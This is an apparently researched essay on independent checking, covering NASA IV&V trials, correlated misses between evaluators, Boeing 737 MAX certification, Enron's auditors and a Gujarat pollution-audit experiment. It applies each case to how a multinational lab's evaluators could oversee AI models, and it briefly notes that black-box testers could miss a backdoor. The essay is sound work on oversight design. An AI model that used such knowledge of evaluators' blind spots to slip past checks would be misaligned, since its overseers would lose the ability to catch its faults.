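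Page did not expect IV&V to reduce the number of errors that developers made. The hope was that checkers would find errors sooner, because the cost of correcting one roughly doubles with each stage of development. The projects spent about 30 per cent of their money on the last two rounds of testing, and Page supposed that half of this, or 15 per cent of the total, went on correcting errors. Moving those corrections one stage earlier would halve their cost:

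15 per cent ÷ 2 = 7.5 per cent of the development cost saved

But the IV&V team took about 15 per cent of the development effort. Even if everything went to plan, savings during development would cover only about half of that cost. The rest would have to come from cheaper maintenance, where Page expected the largest benefits.

Page set demanding targets in advance, including halving the share of errors found after acceptance testing began and cutting the relative cost of correcting late errors by 20 to 25 per cent. Page, McGarry and Card published the results in the mid-1980s in *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*. They used measures such as productivity, reliability and ease of maintenance, and concluded that IV&V had neither helped the process nor improved the product.

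This evidence counts against the view that a separate team is bound to help, but it comes from only four projects. Nobody assigned IV&V to them at random, and their computers broke down every six to eight hours, which could easily have affected the comparison. Page also worked for Computer Sciences Corporation, the company whose developers the IV&V teams were checking. Most importantly, the projects had an average staff of only five or six. People in such a small group can keep track of each other's work more easily than the several companies that wrote the shuttle's software.

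James Arthur, with Gröner, Hayhurst and Holloway (1999), later ran an experiment with two separate development groups, only one of which had IV&V. NASA's Langley Research Center paid for it, and the checkers used a method developed by the US Army. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), an earlier report on the project, says the experiment was meant to test whether IV&V finds faults earlier, makes them quicker to remove and leaves a more robust product. This was closer to a controlled experiment than the Goddard trial, but it had only one group on each side. If one group had better programmers, the comparison could not separate their skill from the effect of the checkers, so it can't settle the disagreement.

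The most favourable figures come from people with a stake in the answer. Bill Jackson, then acting director of the IV&V centre, told SpaceNews that its engineers had caught 248 software flaws in six years, about 41 a year, that could have caused the loss of a mission and possibly of lives. Calculating a return on investment from that number requires guessing how many of those flaws the developers would have found anyway and how many of the rest would have caused a disaster, and both guesses could easily be too optimistic.

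The Air Force buys IV&V rather than selling it, so its opinion is somewhat more persuasive. It told the National Academies committee that its checkers had found errors that would otherwise have been missed. It also thought that a capable IV&V team encouraged developers to work more carefully. Comparing lists of faults would miss this benefit, because the lists don't include faults that developers avoided.

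### Separate checkers can miss the same fault

People who argue for a second team usually assume that it will catch what the first one misses. IEEE relied on a similar idea when it suggested, in a standard, checking software against a separately written prototype. The prototype could contain the same error as the software and so hide it, but IEEE considered this unlikely if the two came from independent sources.

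John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested that idea in 1986. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, they had students at two American universities work separately to write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million test cases, and most failed on fewer than one in a thousand. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases, far more often than independence predicts, and eight failed together on two cases. Some of the shared failures involved programs from different universities.

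Different students went wrong in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder, so copying isn't needed to explain their shared mistakes. The experiment concerned writing programs, not checking them, so applying it to evaluators requires a further inference. But some faults in AI models are surely harder to find than others, which is enough to make separate teams miss the same ones.

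A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let p₁ be the chance that the first checker misses a fault, and p₂ the chance that the second one does. Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The variance of each checker's result, a measure of how much it varies from fault to fault, is then p₁(1 − p₁) for the first and p₂(1 − p₂) for the second. If the checkers were independent, they would both miss a fault with probability p₁p₂. The correlation r measures how far the true probability is from this, relative to the two variances:

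r = (chance that both miss − p₁p₂) ÷ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Rearranging this gives:

**chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

Suppose that each checker misses one fault in five, so both miss rates are 0.2:

- with r = 0, the chance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04
- with r = 0.5, the chance is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12

If one checker misses 20 out of 100 faults, a second checker with the same miss rate would catch 16 of those 20 if its misses were independent of the first's, leaving four undetected. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, the second would catch only eight, leaving 12.

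Two teams' misses can be correlated even if the teams never speak to each other. Suppose that half of all faults are easy and both teams always find them, while each team misses a hard fault 40 per cent of the time. Each team then misses 20 per cent of all faults. Both miss a hard fault with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so both miss 8 per cent of all faults. That is twice the 4 per cent expected if their misses were independent, and corresponds to a correlation of r = 0.25.

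The formula also shows that a less skilled team can be the better choice for a second check. If the first team misses 20 per cent of faults and the second misses 40 per cent for unrelated reasons, the chance that both miss a fault is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. With two teams that each miss 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 0.12. A joint lab that picked its evaluators only for individual skill could therefore end up with several excellent teams that all overlooked the same problems.

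A different nationality does not by itself make r small. Evaluators from B may have studied the same papers as A's training team, perhaps at the same universities. They may use the same question sets and testing software, and have the same AI model grade the answers. If that model can't recognise a subtly dangerous answer, both teams will pass it. IEEE tells checkers to test any tools they share with developers, but exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long record of use. This exemption looks risky for AI models, because if both teams used a popular question set with nothing in Polish, they would miss a fault that appears only in Polish.

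Foreign evaluators would help more if they brought different knowledge or methods. Polish testers would be more likely to test in Polish, and people who knew how B's hospitals kept their records might think of failures that A's staff would never consider. Using different methods could matter even more than coming from different countries. Three teams with only black-box access could all miss the same backdoor, whatever their nationality, while a team that searched the training data might find it.

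A joint lab could measure r instead of guessing it. Someone outside both teams would plant a known fault in each of 50 small models and give all the models to both teams. If each team missed 10 faults and their misses were independent, both teams would miss about two of the same faults. If they missed six of the same faults, r would be 0.5. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so the result would be only a rough guide, but it would show whether the second team was adding much before anyone relied on that team.

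## The Boeing 737 MAX: checking by the maker and by foreign authorities

NASA pays people outside a project to check its most important software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American airliner, but it leaves much of the checking to employees of the company that designed it. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators published an unusually detailed record of what the Boeing employees who did this checking knew and whom they told. Regulators from other countries then re-examined the aircraft, which the United States had certified, much as B and C might re-examine a model that A's staff had trained.

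### Why the regulator relies on the maker's staff

Before airlines can fly a new design, the manufacturer has to show that it meets the safety rules, and the FAA has to agree. US law lets the FAA delegate much of its side of this work to qualified employees of the manufacturer, known as authorised representatives. Boeing paid and supervised its representatives, but they were supposed to act for the FAA when they checked an aircraft.

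The FAA delegates certification work to the manufacturer because the manufacturer has most of the expertise and information. It has done so for more than 50 years, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In many cases, company employees do over 90 per cent of the work. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign regulators, counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's certification unit. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. Most other countries' aviation authorities also delegate certification work.

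The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and do anything new or critical itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approving the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91.

The representatives had also become less independent. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who each dealt directly with someone at the agency. Under a system that the FAA fully introduced in 2009, Boeing chose and managed the representatives, who had to try to settle problems inside the company first. They had neither the managerial nor the financial independence of NASA's checkers. One engineer who had worked under both systems thought the new one lacked a check that the old one had. Under the old system, the engineer told *The Seattle Times*, representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the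 FAA would.

### A late change to the flight-control software

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it handle differently in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. Two sensors measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

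MCAS originally worked only at high speed, in conditions rare on passenger flights, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to low speeds because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not then repeat its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed.

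Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a fault within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move:

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

A pilot could probably cope with that. But the stabiliser would reach its new limit of 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds, and MCAS could then activate again. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic".

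Retraining after a test can change an AI model just as much, so the evaluation team would need to hear about every round of retraining and decide for itself which tests to repeat.

### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing disclosed MCAS to the FAA, but how clearly it explained the system is disputed. The company told the House committee that it had repeatedly described MCAS as new, and had told regulators that the system had been expanded to work at low speeds. FAA staff also saw the expanded version during flight tests.

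In 2013 a group of Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. They feared that calling it a new function would have a "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative approved the plan. Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if pilots of earlier 737s needed simulator training to fly the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the discount could have cost Boeing at least $200 million.

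On the day Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS across several documents and had not updated some of them after the redesign. FAA engineers could not have learned from these documents which sensor readings MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The FAA had at first kept responsibility for approving two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it handed both approvals to Boeing in the last months before certification. It handed over the second just after rejecting a draft that needed corrections.

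The panel believed that fuller FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This judgement is counterfactual but plausible, because a US Air Force tanker already had a version of MCAS that used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and let pilots override it by pulling back on the controls. An FAA engineer who knew both designs would have had an obvious reason to ask why the MAX lacked these safeguards.

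### Two crashes and the warnings before them

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor that a mechanic had fitted the day before. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots kept trying to raise it. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people.

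The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on its way to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it. Indonesia's accident investigators, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, concluded that relying on one sensor had left the flight controls vulnerable to a single failure.

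Boeing's own staff had raised this possibility almost three years earlier. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked by email, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after MCAS activated repeatedly on a test flight, a representative raised concerns about false readings, but colleagues dismissed them. At least four representatives also knew about the test pilot's ten-second reaction. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA about these matters, though not all of them had a duty to do so.

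In the audit formula's terms, Boeing's staff had a fairly high discovery probability and a very low reporting probability. Even their discovery was patchy. In the June 2016 exchange, someone wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down if the sensor was faulty. The project's chief engineer, who approved the more powerful version, later said he hadn't known it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. A checker who works close to the builders can learn what they know, but the builders may not have put that knowledge together themselves.

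In a 2016 Boeing survey of its authorised representatives, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and some 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. A later survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff found that 56 per cent of respondents in the agency's certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including on protecting the 787 airliner against lightning. Moving the checkers from Boeing to the FAA would therefore not have removed all the pressure.

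The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This supports the central finding of the committee's report, which House Republicans called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. An AI lab's evaluation team can likewise complete every test on its list and miss the danger.

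### Foreign experts examine the American work

The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review after the second crash to find out how it had approved the flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, led 28 other members from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX.

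The panel had good access. Between May and September 2019 it met for four weeks in total, questioned FAA and Boeing staff, and spent two weeks reviewing documents held by Boeing. Some members also tried Boeing's engineering simulator. For an AI model, this would be something like development access plus a chance to run a few tests. But the panel did not see what Boeing had told FAA staff in some briefings, and it had no maintenance experts, so it could not judge whether mechanics' training was adequate.

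Its members noticed that the simulator did not reproduce the force a pilot needs to turn the wheel that moves the stabiliser by hand. A crew that had cut the electric power to the stabiliser would depend on that wheel, which could be very hard to turn at high speed. Testers who relied on the simulator alone could have missed this, which is why IEEE tells checkers to test any tools they share with developers.

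The panel also questioned the four-second reaction time. It came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect, and the panel found no studies to support it. Research on airline pilots had found much slower reactions. Boeing and the FAA had both accepted this old assumption, so a second American team might well have accepted it too.

The review ended with 12 main recommendations. These included:

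- more experienced engineers in the FAA office that supervised Boeing
- direct contact between Boeing's representatives and FAA experts, without fear of punishment
- early FAA involvement, with updates whenever the design changed
- assessment of how each change affects the whole aircraft
- safety staff at manufacturers who are independent of the designers and able to influence the design.

Members did not have to agree on every recommendation. This would suit evaluators from several states, because a worried minority could record its view without first persuading everyone else.

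The review is limited evidence for the value of foreign checkers, because two crashes had already drawn attention to MCAS. Finding the cause of a known failure is much easier than finding an unknown fault among thousands of pages. The FAA also chose the panel's subject and told its members not to advise on when the MAX should fly again.

Foreign regulators also had to accept the MAX before their airlines could fly it, so they had a chance to examine it before the crashes. In 2013 the employees who planned how to describe MCAS agreed that their presentation to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) should also treat it as part of speed trim. Having evaluators from different states helps much less if they all depend on A's own summary of what it built.

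### Five authorities decide when the MAX can fly again

China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States did so on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. The FAA acted once it had found similarities between the two accidents. The foreign authorities acted sooner and on weaker evidence, perhaps partly because Boeing was not a company from their own countries.

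Foreign authorities were less willing than usual to accept the FAA's word that Boeing had fixed the 737 MAX. EASA insisted on approving the changes itself, widened its review beyond MCAS and flew its own tests. Canada flew tests too. In September 2020 the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities jointly assessed the new pilot training at London's Gatwick airport.

| Authority | Cleared the MAX to fly | Time after the FAA | Main differences from the FAA |
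|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 November 2020 | – | – |
| Brazil | 25 November 2020 | 1 week | Accepted the FAA's requirements |
| Canada | 20 January 2021 | 9 weeks | Let pilots silence a false stall warning |
| European Union | 27 January 2021 | 10 weeks | Let pilots silence a false stall warning; temporarily banned some high-precision landing approaches |
| China | 2 December 2021 | 54 weeks | Carried out its own review and test flight |

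The FAA (2022) lists three safety problems with MCAS itself: it relied on one sensor, it could activate repeatedly, and it had too much control over the stabiliser. The FAA required new software to address all three, as well as wiring changes and simulator training for pilots. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the independent team of safety and flight-test experts that the agency set up to assess the redesign.

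The foreign checks produced some improvements but did not uncover another fault as serious as MCAS. A false sensor reading can also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the pilot's controls to warn of a stall. This had happened on the Lion Air flight. Canada and EASA let pilots switch off the shaker when its warning was clearly false, so that it would not distract them from the real problem. The FAA considered allowing this but decided against it. EASA also got Boeing to agree to develop a further source of angle-of-attack data, which airlines would add later.

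Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that, during the FAA's re-examination of the MAX, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If so, the company interfered with a test of the assumption about pilot reactions that had proved wrong in the crashes, even while the whole industry was watching. A separate test abroad would have been harder for Boeing to influence, which was another reason to repeat the tests.

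The American grounding lasted 20 months, and Canada and EASA cleared the plane only about two months later. Their reviews may have added more delay than that, because they ran alongside the FAA's and could have slowed it down. China took much longer, and its airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023. Its relations with the United States were poor at the time, so it is difficult to separate safety concerns from politics.

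EASA also had a possible conflict of interest, because Boeing's main rival, Airbus, is European. Yet it cleared the MAX ten weeks after the FAA, with fairly modest extra conditions. This is mildly reassuring for A, which might fear that B's evaluators would use any excuse to block its model. The case also suggests a less drastic option than a veto, in which each member state could decide whether to use the model and add its own conditions. That works for aircraft because a regulator can keep them out of its airspace. It would work less well for a dangerous AI model, which could cause harm in C even if only A had released it.

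### Is delegation still worth defending?

The MAX record partly supports the case for delegation. Boeing's representatives knew things that the FAA did not, and 24 FAA engineers could not have known as much as 1,500 company staff. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe, provided the regulator stays involved. It also noted that only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. If outsiders had replaced all of Boeing's representatives, perhaps nobody would have asked about the single sensor in 2015.

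Even without Boeing's knowledge, the FAA could have asked what had changed since its last review and let worried representatives call it directly. A joint lab may make the best use of the training team's safety experts by having them look for faults and requiring them to report their doubts directly to evaluators from other states. Their managers should not be able to block these reports or base decisions about pay or promotion on them. Company auditors face a similar conflict of interest when the firms they audit pay their fees.

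In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA a say in whom manufacturers appoint as representatives and made it illegal for managers to interfere with the representatives' work. It also required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that move the aircraft without a pilot's command.

Problems remained after the new law passed. In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of Boeing's representatives, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Three years later, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had made retaliation against its representatives harder but not impossible. By then a fuselage panel had blown out of a MAX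 in flight because workers had failed to refit the bolts that held it in place. A later audit by the inspector general found weaknesses in how the FAA supervised production of the 737 and 787, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*.

In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing certify each finished MAX as safe to fly and gave the job to its own inspectors. Since September 2025 it has let Boeing do this again in alternate weeks. A joint lab could also alternate, with the training team's safety staff testing one checkpoint and foreign evaluators the next. If the foreign evaluators kept finding more faults than the safety staff did, the lab would have a reason to stop letting the training team check its own work.

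## Auditors: independence rules after Enron and a field trial in Gujarat

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. These auditors still look more independent than Boeing's representatives were, because they work for separate firms with their own managers and many other clients. The collapse of the American energy company Enron in 2001 showed how badly this arrangement can fail, and led to unusually detailed rules for keeping auditors independent. A later trial in India tested what happens when the people being inspected no longer choose or pay their inspectors.

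### What Andersen knew about Enron

Enron hid debts and inflated its profits through outside partnerships, some run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen also did some of Enron's internal auditing, so its external audit was partly a check of its own work.

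In February 2001, Andersen's staff met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to Fox News (2015), an accountant's email described a discussion of Fastow's conflicts of interest and how much he was earning from a partnership. The staff at the meeting estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year and concluded that Andersen could manage the risks. Carl Bass, one of the firm's experts on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

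Andersen therefore had a fairly high discovery probability and a low reporting probability. This is awkward for DeAngelo's argument that a big auditor has too many other clients to risk covering up for one. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion a year, so Enron's share of it was tiny:

$52 million ÷ $9,000 million = 0.6 per cent

Andersen risked the other 99.4 per cent of its business and lost it. Its staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It stopped auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had collapsed.

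The most likely explanation is that Enron mattered far more to the partners in Houston who ran the audit than to the firm as a whole. A joint lab could have the same problem if B's government wants every fault reported but the evaluator it sends hopes for a job with the company that trains A's models.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley rules

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The original text, *Public Law 107-204* (2002), bars an auditor from selling certain other services to a company it audits, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets and running the internal audit. The auditor may still give tax advice if the company's audit committee approves it beforehand.

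The ban on consulting for audit clients stops auditors from judging their own work and removes a way for companies to punish them quietly. A company that dismisses its auditor has to explain why, but it can cancel a consulting contract without anyone noticing. A similar ban in a joint lab would stop evaluators from repairing the safeguards they test. This is a drawback, since the person who broke a safeguard may know best how to fix it. Evaluators could still explain in detail how they broke it and leave the repair to the training team.

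The act also requires the partner who leads an audit, and the one who reviews it, to leave that client after five consecutive years. The firm can stay indefinitely, and the new partner inherits its files and junior staff, so the firm keeps much of what it knows about the client.

Another rule bars a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top executives or finance officers worked on that audit for the firm in the previous year. The penalty falls on the audit firm, so it has a reason to monitor its own staff. But a year is short. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, was a former Andersen accountant who had joined Enron in 1991, so this rule would not have disqualified Andersen.

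Management also lost control over hiring the auditor. Every listed company's audit committee must now appoint the auditor, set its pay and settle its disputes with management. The committee's members are directors who take no fees from the company beyond their board pay. The company must pay whatever the committee decides the audit needs. Auditors must tell the committee which alternative accounting treatments they discussed with management and which they preferred. Employees can complain to the committee anonymously.

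In a joint lab, council members from B and C could form this committee. They would hear about disputed test results as well as the final verdict, and A's engineers could write to them without going through a manager. Boeing's representatives had no such committee when they worried about a single sensor.

### A public board to inspect the auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* gives it five full-time members, exactly two of whom must be or have been certified accountants. If one of those two is the chair, they must have stopped practicing at least five years earlier. This gives the board some inside knowledge without giving accountants a majority. A joint lab could use the same rules to choose the people who supervise its evaluators.

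Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies, in proportion to their market value. It can't keep the fines it collects, which pay for accounting students' scholarships. This removes a financial motive for false alarms, which an evaluation team would have if its budget grew with every fault it reported.

The levy has not made the board fully independent, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, must approve its budget. In January 2026 the SEC approved $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before, according to CAQ (2026). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) suggests that the inspectors are under pressure to be lenient with the largest firms. That is a suspicion, but a joint lab should still ask who approves its evaluators' budget as well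 as who funds it.

### Are new auditors worse?

Congress did not make companies change audit firms, but it asked the Government Accountability Office, its investigative agency, to study the idea. In 2003 the office advised against it for the time being. Most large audit firms had told the office that a new auditor's first year would cost over 20 per cent more than usual, though they had an interest in keeping their clients.

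The European Union decided otherwise in 2014, and listed companies, banks and insurers must now change audit firms after ten years. FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014) reports that the limit can rise to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The old firm then can't audit the company again for four years. Rotation is meant to avoid a "familiarity threat", the risk that auditors grow too close to a client, according to guidelines from CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators. The partners leading an audit must step down from it after seven years at most and can't return for three, according to Accountancy Europe (2022).

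Researchers disagree about whether familiarity is the bigger danger. Several American studies found more audit problems early in an auditor's relationship with a client. *Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) found that, among companies that went bankrupt, newer auditors had more often failed to warn of it. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years with a company, and found no evidence that it became more likely after a long relationship.

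Other results support rotation. *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) reported that audit partners in Australia who had stayed with a client for more than seven years were less likely to raise doubts about a struggling company's survival. That study followed individual partners, while the American ones followed whole firms, so both findings could be right. A firm may need years to learn a client's business, while a partner who stays that long may become too friendly with the client.

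All these comparisons are weaker because companies usually choose when to change auditors. A company in trouble may well dismiss or lose its auditor, and the new one then looks bad because it has taken on a bad client. The evidence from Italy is better because the country had long required listed companies to change audit firms after nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change. But *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) found that auditors became stricter in the last three years before they had to leave.

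So forced rotation may make departing auditors more willing to report problems and their replacements less able to find them. Both Italian studies measure audit quality indirectly, through patterns in company accounts. Their results still fit the idea that distance from a client helps auditors report problems but makes the problems harder to find.

A joint lab could soften the loss by replacing its evaluators gradually. If everyone serves four years and the whole team leaves together, nobody on the team has any experience of the lab in one year out of every four. If a quarter of the team leaves each year, three-quarters always have at least a year's experience. The average number of newcomers is the same in both cases. Evaluators would have to repeat some of the learning anyway, because they have to study every new model afresh.

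### The Gujarat trial

Rotating auditors does little good if those being audited still choose the next one. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, who visited three times a year to measure emissions. No auditor could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But the factories hired and paid the auditors, and everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable.

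*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the regulator to test a different system. The sample was 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to the new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one.

The new system changed four things:

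- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the backchecks earned more.

Under the old system factories paid only about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples. Many auditors had probably not taken all of them. The accuracy bonus did not raise the average fee. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the best half 52,500:

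(0.25 × 35,000) + (0.25 × 40,000) + (0.5 × 52,500) = 45,000 rupees

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories still under the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7 per cent of airborne particle readings were above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

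Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly reported 28.8 per cent of readings as legal. The new system cut this by 23.4 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. The figures also allow a rough estimate of how often a real violation came to light. The colleges found about 44.3 per cent of readings above the limit under the old system and 38.5 per cent under the new one:

- old system: (44.3 − 28.8) ÷ 44.3 = 35 per cent of violations reported
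- new system: (38.5 − 5.4) ÷ 38.5 = 86 per cent of violations reported

This estimate is approximate because it treats every error as a hidden violation, but the improvement is very large. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the factory was not paying them, so the improvement did not come only from finding better auditors. Nobody brought in auditors from another country. For a joint lab, this suggests that changing who chooses and pays the evaluators could achieve a lot before anyone considers their nationality.

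About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary) lower under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties on factories slightly over the limit, but used them more than 70 per cent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. Factories cut pollution where honest reports were likely to lead to punishment. A training team might likewise ignore honest evaluators if the council released its models regardless of the findings.

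### Four changes at once

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, and they also argue that the changes depend on each other. Backchecks give an auditor little reason to be honest if factories can still hire whoever is most lenient. Random assignment won't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, and without backchecks, auditors could keep the extra money from a higher fee instead of spending it on measurements.

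The evidence for the bonus's effect is weaker. Reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, when the bonus began. But all the new system's auditors became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. A joint lab that copied only the cheapest part of the system, such as random assignment, could not count on the same results.

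The trial also can't show how much of the rise from 35 to 86 per cent came from auditors measuring properly and how much from auditors admitting what they already knew. An auditor who had never taken a sample didn't know how much the factory polluted, and the higher fee paid for measuring it.

AI evaluation is harder to check than pollution. Two competent people who sample the same pipe should get similar numbers, but two red-teams can attack the same model in good faith and find different faults. If a lab paid evaluators for agreeing with each other, they might all run the same predictable tests. The lab would do better to reward them for finding faults planted in test models and penalize false alarms.

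Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that assigns auditors automatically, so neither auditors nor regulators can choose who audits a factory. Factories still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price. The trial's four authors belong to J-PAL, a research network, so it isn't a neutral judge of the reform's success. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and backcheckers might eventually start to collude.

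### American inspectors and Chinese audit papers

Unlike the inspectors in Gujarat, who could enter the factories, the PCAOB could not get into audit firms in China for many years. It has the power to inspect any firm that audits a company listed in the United States, even if the firm is abroad. But China treated audit papers as possible state secrets and would not let foreign regulators examine them freely. Chinese audit firms risked breaking Chinese law if they handed over the papers, and broke American law if they withheld them.

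The SEC first put pressure on the firms. The Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks faced a six-month ban from auditing US-traded companies after they refused to give the SEC documents for fraud investigations. The SEC later dropped the ban and fined them $500,000 each, according to International Tax Review's *Sigh of relief for Big 4 in China*. Inspectors still could not see the files, because only the Chinese government could grant access.

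In 2020 the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, whose shares traded in New York, admitted that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which shifted pressure to the companies and, through them, to Beijing. According to SEC rules, the PCAOB must determine whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. If so, companies that use those firms must disclose this. After three consecutive years without full access, the SEC would have to ban trading in their shares. The PCAOB made its first such finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021 (PCAOB, 2021).

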